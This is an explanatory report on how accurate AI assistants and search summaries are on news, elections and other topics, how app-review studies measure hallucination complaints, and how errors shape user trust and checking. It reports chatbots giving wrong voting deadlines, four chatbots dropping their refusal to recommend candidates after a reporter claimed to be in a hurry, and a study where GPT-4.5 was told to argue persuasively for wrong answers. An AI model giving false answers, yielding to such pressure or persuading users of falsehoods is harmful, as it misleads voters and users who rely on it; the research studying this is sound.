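In the largest test of AI assistants on news, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The BBC led an earlier round and worked with the EBU on this one.

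In the EBU-BBC report, 45% of AI-generated answers had at least one significant issue, and this was the figure that spread. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* is a typical headline, but "error" is too strong because the 45% includes sourcing problems, and a source can be missing or wrong even when the text is true. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

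Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. That was more than double the rate of the other assistants and raised the average considerably. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that results had improved somewhat since the BBC's round earlier that year.

The broadcasters know news well, but they also have a stake in the result. In their report, the EBU and BBC argue that publishers need more control over how AI companies use their content, and a high error rate supports that argument. They were looking for ways to continue the work on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 numbers, which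 describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

### Voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions are far closer to real searches than those in SimpleQA. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

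Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each product gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged roughly 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) repeats an example from NPR's coverage in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed it could have registered too late.

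NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection matters because API tests may not measure what ordinary users see. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Publishing that comparison would help, particularly because Anthropic says Claude needs web search to find recent information, so an answer can depend on whether search is switched on.

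Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that deliberately tried to draw out a particular response, apparently referring to a separate NPR test in which reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, in most cases once the reporter claimed to be in a hurry. Those four chatbots' refusals were unreliable even if every name they listed was correct.

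### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Other researchers tested chatbots on elections in 2026 and got quite different numbers. In May, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Each team asked different questions and counted different things, so the lower figure of 13.9% from October doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots improved rapidly.

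| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Difficult trivia | Wrong answer to the question | 9% of Overviews |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% of answers |
| Nix | Voting | Incomplete or outdated answer | Nearly a third of answers |
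| Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of answers |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Cited statement that the cited pages don't support | 43% of cited statements |
| EBU | News | At least one significant issue | 45% of answers |

The rates in this table depend on what each study counted, so they don't show that Overviews are five times as reliable as news assistants. The EBU's rate would be 20% if it had counted only major accuracy problems, and Oumi's would be 61% if it had counted every Overview that was wrong or not fully supported. News assistants would then have the lower rate.

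Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, because each added fact is another chance to be wrong, just as each added step in a feature is. An assistant that gives longer answers will therefore score worse on a test that counts answers with any error, even if its individual facts are just as accurate.

A product can lower its rate of false answers by answering fewer questions, which may be sensible or merely unhelpful, so a fair comparison needs both the rate of false answers and the rate of non-answers. In the voting test, 32% of responses to Spanish questions were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

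Differences within one test are easier to interpret than differences between tests, because the questions and the marking are the same. For example, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT on voting is more informative than the gap between ChatGPT on voting and Gemini on news. Each result still applies only to the subject and month tested, and none of these rates can be applied to a transcription tool or a spreadsheet assistant.

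### Newer models

Oumi's two rounds of testing show the change over time most clearly, because Oumi compared the two models on the questions for which it could collect Overviews both times. The gain of six percentage points is too large to be luck on a test of this size. But Google may also have changed its search system between October and February, so the model may not account for all of the gain.

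It is less obvious why support from the linked pages got worse while accuracy improved. Oumi suggests that newer models that reason before answering may hallucinate more. Models that learned more facts in training may also give more correct answers that aren't in the pages they link to. If Overviews have also become longer, that would reduce support too, since the linked pages might not back up each added claim.

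Other results are mixed. The EBU and BBC saw some improvement during 2025. But NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). This rate can rise even while models improve, if they begin to answer questions they used to decline.

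Products change faster than researchers can test them. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, a month after the Times published Oumi's results. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google began replacing many of its written summaries with plain lists of links around 2 February 2026, while the report's study of voting answers was under way. In response to NPR's propaganda test, Microsoft changed Bing so that the questions it had failed no longer produce a summary. This protects anyone who types those exact questions, but repeating the test with them would show an improvement even if the feature were no better at anything else.

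## What users report in app reviews

Reviews in Apple's App Store and on Google Play show which AI failures people notice in ordinary use and mind enough to write about, whereas researchers who test AI features usually choose the questions themselves. There are too many reviews to read them all, so researchers use software to find the relevant ones and then read a sample.

### How researchers mine reviews

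First, a program copies the reviews from the store with their dates and star ratings. Filters remove reviews in other languages and very short ones such as "good app". A keyword search or a language model then picks out the reviews about AI, and other software sorts them by topic and tone. Finally, people read a sample to check how well the software worked.

Excluding short reviews can change the results considerably. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, a study of reviews of six chatbots, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) dropped every review of fewer than ten words, which removed 66% of the English reviews. Short reviews are more likely to be praise, so the remaining ones were more critical than the full set. Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, dropped reviews of fewer than five words, and AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025), in *Understanding the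 Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, dropped those of three words or fewer.

A review may also be older than the AI feature. AlMulla and colleagues looked up when each app first generated content with AI and discarded about 1.7 million earlier reviews. Massenon and colleagues, who studied reports of hallucination, describe no such step. Their reviews start in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so some complaints may be about older chatbots that did not use a large language model.

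| Study | Reviews collected | Reviews analysed | How the researchers selected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenon and colleagues | 3 million, of 90 apps | 1,000 | Keywords, then a score or a random draw |
| AlMulla and colleagues | 4.3 million, of 193 apps | 1.04 million, of 171 apps | A language model removed uninformative reviews |
| Chhetri and colleagues | 3.9 million, of 292 apps | 894,000 | A language model kept reviews about AI features |
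| Hossain and colleagues | 54,748, of 6 apps | 17,012 | English reviews of at least ten words |

### Reports of hallucination

Massenon and colleagues searched their 3 million reviews for words such as "chatbot" and "generated", which left about 350,000. They searched those for phrases such as "made up" and "bot is lying", which left about 20,000. Two researchers then read 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 reported a hallucination.

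Of the 350 reports, 38% described a false statement, 25% described nonsense or an irrelevant answer, and 15% described something the AI had invented. The other 22% covered self-contradiction, lapses of tone or role, malformed images and endless repetition.

These shares depend on the researchers' broad definition of hallucination. Under the narrower definition, only the false statements and inventions clearly count, and they make up 53% of the reports, or about 185 reviews. Self-contradictions would add some more.

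The boundaries between the types are also unclear. In their examples, Massenon and colleagues classified a poem that repeated "cat" ten times as nonsense, although they have a separate type for repetition. They classified a picture of a dog with five legs as invented information, although they have a type for malformed images. If they sorted the other reviews the same way, the shares of the smaller types are too low.

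Reviews that reported a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars. Reviews that mentioned AI without reporting one averaged 3.5, and the apps as a whole averaged 3.9.

### Problems with the hallucination figures

Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the reviews flagged for AI errors report a hallucination. They divided the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 flagged reviews, but they had read only 1,000 of those reviews. Their estimate is correct only if none of the other 19,000 reported a hallucination.

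The true share depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews, and they give two incompatible accounts. If they drew reviews at random from each category of app, the 35% they confirmed should hold for all 20,000, or about 7,000 reports. If a program scored all 20,000 and they read the 1,000 with the highest scores, the share is probably between 1.75% and 35%. In both cases 1.75% is a minimum, yet the researchers use it to describe hallucination as a low-frequency error. Others have repeated the figure. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) gives it as the share of AI error reports that concern hallucinations.

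The program's reported precision doesn't match either. Massenon and colleagues give the precision, the share of selected reviews that were what the researchers wanted, as 0.65, but 350 out of 1,000 is 0.35.

The paper also gives a recall of 0.78, which means that the program found 78% of the confirmed reports. The precision and recall would both be correct if the program had flagged about 420 of the 1,000 reviews and been right about 273 of them, since 273 is 65% of 420 and 78% of 350. But the 1,000 would then have to include hundreds of reviews that the program had not flagged, so they could not simply be the ones it scored highest. The precision is therefore consistent with a random sample but not with a sample of the top-scoring reviews, and a random sample would not explain the 1.75%.

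How the researchers selected reviews also matters for interpreting the star ratings. The program raised a review's score for strongly negative language, and it added a bonus for one or two stars if the review already looked relevant. A four-star review saying "makes things up now and then, still useful" was therefore less likely to reach the top 1,000. If the researchers read the top-scoring reviews, this selection partly explains both the low average of 1.8 stars and the finding that these reviews had a more negative tone.

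A fairer test would be to read several hundred of the 20,000 reviews chosen at random, regardless of stars or tone. The gap might well remain, since false answers plausibly annoy people. Even that would not prove that the false answers caused the low ratings, because someone already annoyed by the price may mention a wrong answer as one more complaint.

### Praise for AI and complaints about apps

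AlMulla and colleagues report more favourable findings in the April 2026 version of their study. They chose apps whose main purpose is to generate text, images, audio or video, and used a language model to give each review one topic. When they checked the labels by hand, the best version of their method was right 91% of the time.

Of the reviews about AI performance, 80% were positive and about 18% reported limitations. The limitations included poor memory, inaccurate answers, inconsistent conversation and slow responses, so the 18% is not a rate of hallucination. It could also be off by roughly eight percentage points in either direction, because the researchers hand-coded 762 reviews across eight AI topics, or about 95 per topic. Of the reviews about content quality, 21% expressed dissatisfaction, often because the app had not followed the prompt.

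Reviews on AI topics averaged 4.2 stars, and reviews on other topics averaged 2.8. AlMulla and colleagues take this as a sign that low ratings often come from payment and technical problems rather than from the AI itself. Part of the gap, however, arises because some topics attract mostly one kind of review, such as complaints about "technical difficulties" or praise for "creative potential". AI performance and content quality are fairer topics to compare because reviewers could easily praise or criticise either one. They averaged 4.2 and 3.7 stars, so the favourable picture mostly holds, though less strongly for content quality.

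For apps available on both Google Play and Apple's App Store, reviews about AI performance averaged 4.2 stars on Google Play and 3.3 on the App Store. Because the apps were the same, most of that difference probably comes from who writes reviews in each store. A gap of about one star between two apps is therefore weak evidence that one has better AI if their reviews come from different stores.

Some reviewers complained that AI assistants failed at simple tasks that older software had handled well. One wrote, "Can't even set an alarm by voice." AlMulla and colleagues do not count these complaints separately but include them in a topic that covers features such as voice control. That topic accounted for about 2% of all reviews, and 68% of the reviews on it were positive.

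The complaint that a voice assistant failed to set an alarm is probably uncommon, but it is unusually clear evidence of unreliability. People who set alarms by voice last year know exactly what the assistant should do, and they notice at once when it doesn't. A search for words about falsehood, like the one Massenon and colleagues ran, would miss this complaint because the assistant said nothing false.

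### Scanners, sums and wrong answers

Chhetri and colleagues included any app that advertised an AI feature, so their 292 apps range from chatbots to document scanners. They used a language model to split each review into separate points of praise and complaint. Two people checked 213 of these points and judged 92% of them valid. This table compares how many reviews praised or criticised AI features in four areas.

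| Area | Reviews with praise | Reviews with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 46,886 | 32,040 |
| Languages | 34,715 | 37,549 |
| Maths | 19,426 | 36,353 |
| Voice | 14,143 | 38,999 |

The matches are rough; some praise for maths, for example, probably belongs under a separate topic about solving problems from photos. Still, reviewers were clearly happier with the answers than with the voice features.

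The most common complaint was about scanners, and it appeared in 62,598 reviews (7% of the total). If an app misreads an equation in a photo, it may solve the wrong equation correctly and still give the student a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the answer might blame the AI's maths.

Chhetri and colleagues name scanning, price and access, and the AI's limited understanding as the largest areas of complaint. Their ranking counts distinct phrases, so a thousand people who wrote "wrong answer" would add only one to the count. Ranked by number of reviews, complaints about answer quality rise from fourteenth out of fifteen to fifth, just ahead of price and access. Wrong and incomplete answers therefore bother more people than the published ranking suggests.

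Across 41,499 reviews, users both praised and criticised the AI. One reviewer called an AI "outstanding" but warned that it sometimes got simple maths wrong, "so you have to stay on your toes". This reviewer values the app and knows where to be careful, which is close to calibrated trust and would not show in a star rating alone.

In reviews of six chatbots, Hossain and colleagues found the most negative comments on advertising, sign-in problems, server errors and subscription prices. Only 65 reviews were about advertising, and 91% of those were negative. None of the twenty largest topics was specifically about false answers.

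The software grouped reviews by similar wording, which works well for complaints about a "phone number" or a "subscription". It did much worse with trust, where its labels almost never agreed with those of human readers. People can describe a false answer in many ways, so complaints about false answers may have been scattered across other topics, and the results don't show that users found the answers accurate.

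The six chatbots' average ratings do not indicate their accuracy either. Claude had the lowest average, 3.19 stars, but it also had the most reviews about sign-in problems and message limits. Copilot had the highest, 3.99, but it had a higher error rate than ChatGPT, which averaged 3.86, in the test of voting questions before the US midterms. That test covered only one subject.

### How people spot a false answer

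App reviewers seldom explain how they knew an answer was wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university to describe hallucinations they had seen and how they identified them. Of the 87 comments that described a problem, nearly a quarter were about incorrect or non-existent sources. Invented information was the next most common problem. Other comments described answers that sounded confident but were wrong, such as code for an Arduino (a small programmable circuit board) that looked correct but did not work.

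Invented material of all kinds made up only 15% of the app-store reports, so the students seem to encounter it more often, perhaps because they ask for sources more than most app users do. Shoufan and Esmaeil also suspect that students report these errors most because they are easy to check. A quick search can show that a paper doesn't exist, but finding a flaw in an argument can take expertise. The same bias probably affects app reviews, since most users would notice if an app called Paris the capital of England, but few would notice a slightly wrong date in the history of a small town.

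Students gave 96 usable comments about how they identify hallucinations, and 46% of these described a check. Most checks involved consulting another source, such as lecture slides, or running the code. In the rest, students went back to the same model, for example by asking the question again. This can expose a guess, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

The other 54% of comments described relying on impressions, such as an answer that "doesn't make sense". This catches nonsense but not well-written false answers. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations at all. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test whether the students were as good at finding errors as they believed. Students in other subjects, or people with less technical training, may well do worse.

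### What reviews leave out

Few users write reviews. Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app had a reported 22.8 million downloads, but according to *Public Perception of the German COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App Corona-Warn-App* (2021), only about 0.7% of the people who downloaded it left a rating, and about half of those wrote anything. The written reviews were also harsher. On iPhones, 75% of all ratings had five stars, but one star was the most common rating among those with a written review. The app did not involve generative AI and was unusually political, so the exact figures may not apply to other apps. But researchers who analyze the text of reviews will always miss people who left only a star rating.

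People who write app reviews are not a random sample of users. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes two reasons, both from work by Hu and colleagues. People with middling experiences write reviews less often than people who are delighted or furious, and people who expect to like a product are more likely to get it. The second reason applies to an AI app that someone chose to install, but not to a feature that a company switched on for everyone. Some built-in features can't be reviewed separately. Apple's notification summaries, for example, are part of the iPhone's operating system, which has no App Store page. Reviews are therefore better evidence about chatbots and photo apps than about AI features that people didn't choose.

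Some reviews are also fake. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 60,431 fake reviews, of which 8,607 were still in Apple's store. Fake and genuine reviews have much the same wording, according to *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024), so software can't reliably remove the fakes without information about the accounts that posted them.

App reviews leave out errors that users didn't notice. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, found many complaints about characters that forgot what users had told them. Reviews about deceptive design were harder to find, partly because users often don't recognise it. False answers are probably underreported for the same reason. A student who never learns that a homework answer was wrong may even give the app five stars.

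People who delete an app after a few bad answers often don't leave a review. If complaints about an app fall, the app may have improved or its unhappy users may have left, and it is impossible to tell which from reviews alone.

When people report an error, they seldom include enough detail for anyone to check it. AlMulla and colleagues found that users complain about wrong output without giving the prompt or the answer. Without these details, a researcher can't tell whether the AI was wrong, the user misunderstood it, or the app misread a photo. In a sample of 96 replies from developers, 30% asked for more information, and only 2% said the problem had been fixed.

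Reviews don't record how many answers an app gave. An app with 500 complaints about wrong answers may have given a thousand answers or a billion, so the number of complaints isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

Finally, reviews go out of date. A complaint from 2023 can stay on an app's page long after the developer has replaced the model that caused it. Reviews are dated, but they usually don't name the model behind the app. The reviews that Massenon and colleagues studied end in December 2024, and those in the chatbot study by Hossain and colleagues end in May 2026.

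## How errors change trust and reliance

An error changes a user's trust only if the user notices it, however harmful it is. The user then blames something, such as the feature, the web page behind the answer or their own typing, and trusts it less. Afterwards they may check more answers, use the feature less or carry on as before.

### Noticing

If a feature got 9 of every 100 answers wrong and a user noticed only 3 of those errors, the feature would seem 97% reliable to that user, when it was actually 91% reliable. A rival feature with only 5 wrong answers in 100, all of them obvious, would seem 95% reliable, so the user would prefer the less reliable feature.

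People miss more errors when they know little about the subject and when the answer is fluent. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and asked how sure they were of each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, right or wrong.

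In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. Students were evidently better at resisting false answers than true ones, though more than half still gave up a correct answer. The last conversation was about a question the student had been least sure about, and the model was no less persuasive when it was wrong than when it was right.

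A third experiment, with 420 students, compared a conversation with a bare answer. In the last round, the model always argued for a wrong answer, though the students had been 95% sure of the right one on average. It persuaded 42% of those who had a conversation with it and 17% of those who saw only a one-line answer. A search summary falls somewhere in between, since it gives reasons but doesn't argue back. Ordinary features aren't instructed to persuade people, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be in daily use.

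### Learning from feedback

The third experiment also varied what the students had seen before that last round. The model had been right in all four earlier rounds or wrong in all four, and the students either learned the correct answer after each round or didn't. The table shows the share of students who switched from their right answer to the model's wrong one after a conversation.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
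|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on a model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Students who had correctly learned from feedback that the model was reliable were more likely to follow it when it made its first error, and 67% did so because of what they had learned.

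A questionnaire would also have picked up some distrust among the students that had no visible effect on their reliance. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated how often the assistant was incorrect on a seven-point scale, giving 4.0 to one that had always been wrong and 3.0 to one that had always been right. Yet in the last round the two assistants were about equally persuasive, at 89% and 90%.

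Students' trust in the model started high and fell only when there was evidence of error, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to gain trust as the model proved reliable. If this holds outside the laboratory, how well people calibrate their trust depends on how often they discover errors. They will learn within minutes that a search summary sent them to a closed pharmacy, but may never learn that it gave the wrong founding date for a museum.

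Telling people how accurate an AI is can substitute for feedback. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies in game show transcripts with help from an AI adviser. With a poor adviser, they were less accurate than they were alone, because they expected too much of it. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers told them how accurate the adviser was. Users of most built-in AI features aren't given an accuracy figure.

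### Checking

Checking an answer takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. It pays when the chance of an error, multiplied by what the error would cost, is more than the cost of the check:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

Suppose the feature is wrong 9% of the time and a check takes two minutes. If a wrong answer would waste 10 minutes, skipping the check loses 0.9 minutes on average, so the check isn't worth it. If it would waste an hour, skipping the check loses 5.4 minutes on average, so the check is worthwhile. Checking breaks even when a wrong answer would waste about 22 minutes.

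However, the user has to apply this rule with the error rate they believe in. The person who caught only 3 of the 9 errors thinks the rate is 3%. At that rate, if an error wastes an hour, the user seems to lose an average of only 1.8 minutes each use, so they skip a check they should have made. They also miss the chance to discover that the rate is higher.

The rule also assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, the break-even point doubles to about 44 minutes. Checking every answer also takes a lot of time. At two minutes each, 100 answers take more than three hours. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the same point about work, where double-checking can use up the hours that AI was supposed to save.

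Many people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said always. Reasons for not checking included low stakes and lack of time. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

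The 75% figure probably overstates how often people check, since they like to appear careful and the question itself reminds them of checking. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This can catch an absurd answer, but like the engineering students who went by impressions, these people can miss a plausible error, a risk that Kelley and colleagues acknowledge.

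*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded how 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The conditions favored checking, because participants received a small payment for each question and knew about the logging. Some still accepted wrong answers, while others rejected right ones.

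Whether participants checked an answer depended more on their own traits, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others none. The half of participants whose chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" agreed with wrong answers more often than the half whose chatbot had a neutral tone.

Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This is weaker evidence against web search than it seems, because the researchers took each wrong answer from misleading results that searches commonly returned. A quick search could therefore easily seem to confirm the error.

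### From doubt to reliance

People can rely on an AI they doubt, as the students Pal and colleagues interviewed did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026; announced by Analysis Group, 2026) reviews existing studies of how consumers respond to hallucinated advice. It separates reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). The review focuses on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a clinic, and found few direct studies of these in real use.

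Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, and few measured scepticism. So if a new design makes fewer people follow a wrong answer, the results may not show whether people became more suspicious, found the error, or started to reject more answers overall, including right ones.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closer to observing the steps in between. Blanchard and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a model's replies while 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The participants could also use a search engine. The researchers report that the people who relied most on the falsehoods often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over a falsehood and then accepted it. A warning that makes people more doubtful would not necessarily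 have helped them.

False answers can also influence people who have other information. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants chose a medication after reading standardised information and an AI's reply. More severe hallucinations caused larger shifts in participants' understanding of one of the risks.

### Blame

A user who catches an error has to decide what caused it. Someone who blames their own wording will probably rephrase the question and trust the feature as before. Someone who blames an outdated web page may avoid that site, and someone who blames the company may become wary of its other products. There is little evidence on how users judge the cause, but they are probably not very good at it, because the screen shows only the final answer and the mistake may have happened in an earlier, hidden step, as with the misread equation in a scanning app.

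In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback recognised that the consistently wrong assistant was often wrong, but they could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated two explanations almost equally, honest error at 5.7 and deliberate instructions to mislead at 5.9, although the instructions were the real reason.

Companies and courts may also disagree about who is to blame for an error. In a case decided in 2024, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer misleading information, was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

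### Algorithm aversion

When people notice an error, they may lose more trust in the system than they should. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reaction its name. In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants first saw how the model performed on 15 students, how they performed themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

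Among participants who saw both the model's predictions and their own, the model was more accurate, with an average error of 23 percentile points compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. They were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen neither set of predictions. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

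The result held in a different task, ranking US states by airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as people did. It also held when participants chose between the model and another person. The researchers ran one version with 1,036 people, partly because some of their earlier studies had given weaker results. Even participants who had watched the model beat the human were less likely to choose it, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the smaller studies.

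A modest loss of confidence could change behaviour a lot here because people had to choose either the model or the human. After seeing the model err, people were about equally confident in the two, and most of those who felt that way chose the human. Someone using a writing assistant can instead keep two sentences of a draft and rewrite the third. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

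Later research has not found a general dislike of algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, told participants that answers to economic questions came from human economists or from AI chatbots, and asked whether each answer was correct. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans. Antoniou also reviewed earlier work and found mixed results, with some studies showing a preference for algorithms. But participants in the new experiment did not first see an AI make mistakes, so it does little to challenge the original finding of Dietvorst and colleagues.

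Under-use is still common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with people at the military academy at West Point and found that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study counts any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, a much looser test than abandoning a system after seeing it fail.

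People seem to rely on generative AI gradually less as it makes more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

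A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents on a 50-cent task, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25 cents. Participants bid only 6 cents less for the worse tool, although it was worth 20 cents less, so they undervalued the better tool far more than the worse one. This may be partly because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted that they could.

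Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but they found no significant difference in the bids. This is a little surprising, given how annoyed app reviewers sound when an assistant can't set an alarm. However, a bad review doesn't show whether the reviewer stopped using the app.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. These are self-reports of trust, so they don't measure how much anyone's use changed.

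### Why one person can do both

Much of the difference between algorithm aversion and over-reliance comes from which errors people see. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who watched the model learned the true result after every prediction, so they could see each of its mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who got no feedback could only guess whether they were seeing a mistake.

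A single user can be in both positions. Suppose the person whose feature is wrong 9% of the time is a good cook who knows nothing about tax, and asks it 50 questions about cooking and 50 about tax.

| Subject | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Looks | Is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4 of 50 | 3 | 94% reliable | 92% reliable |
| Tax | 5 of 50 | 0 | 100% reliable | 90% reliable |

This user may stop using the feature for recipes, even though 46 of 50 answers were right and they would have caught most of the wrong ones. They may also stop checking its tax answers, where they catch none of the errors and a mistake costs more. Under the rule for checking, checking a tax answer never seems worth the two minutes, because the user has never seen one that was wrong.

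The experiments by Jones and colleagues support part of this account, because the surer students initially were of an answer, the less often the model changed their minds. None of these studies followed people using a real product across subjects they knew well and subjects they knew badly, so the full pattern remains an inference. Some people deliberately do the reverse. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. The participants in *The Decision to Verify* who checked everything, or nothing, did so out of habit, largely regardless of the subject.

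### Whether trust recovers

Trust can recover after an error if people keep seeing good answers. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert. The first round's advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the advice in the other nine rounds was good.

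The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 200 centimetres, saw advice of 300 and settled on 240 had moved 40% of the way. After the bad advice, people did not turn away from the algorithm any more than they did from the human. Over the later rounds, their use of the algorithm's advice rose more than their use of the human's. This contradicts the idea that one mistake permanently ruins an algorithm's reputation.

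With only 87 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference just after the error. The set-up also made recovery easier than it would be at home. Participants saw new advice in every round whether they wanted it or not, learned the true river level each time, and could see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. A phone owner who turns off notification summaries after one bad headline sees none of the good summaries that follow, and has no way to notice if an update fixes the feature.

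Trust can also recover more than it should. Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they used to check AI's results but stopped as they came to trust it. That is reasonable if they stopped because their checks kept finding correct answers, but their trust is misplaced if they had merely stopped noticing errors.

### Uncertainty, sources and explanations

A feature can help users decide what to check by showing how sure it is. Suppose the feature with a 9% error rate marks 20 of its 100 answers as uncertain, and 6 of the 9 errors are among them. A marked answer then has a 30% chance of being wrong. If an error wastes 10 minutes, the average loss is 0.9 minutes per answer at 9% and 3 minutes at 30%, so a two-minute check is worthwhile only at the higher rate. The marks would not help if right and wrong answers were equally likely to be marked.

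The way an AI feature marks uncertainty affects whether people act on it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty marked for the whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. People were not significantly more likely to check wrong answers than right ones when the display marked uncertainty for individual tokens (the small pieces of text that a model works with) or did not mark it at all.

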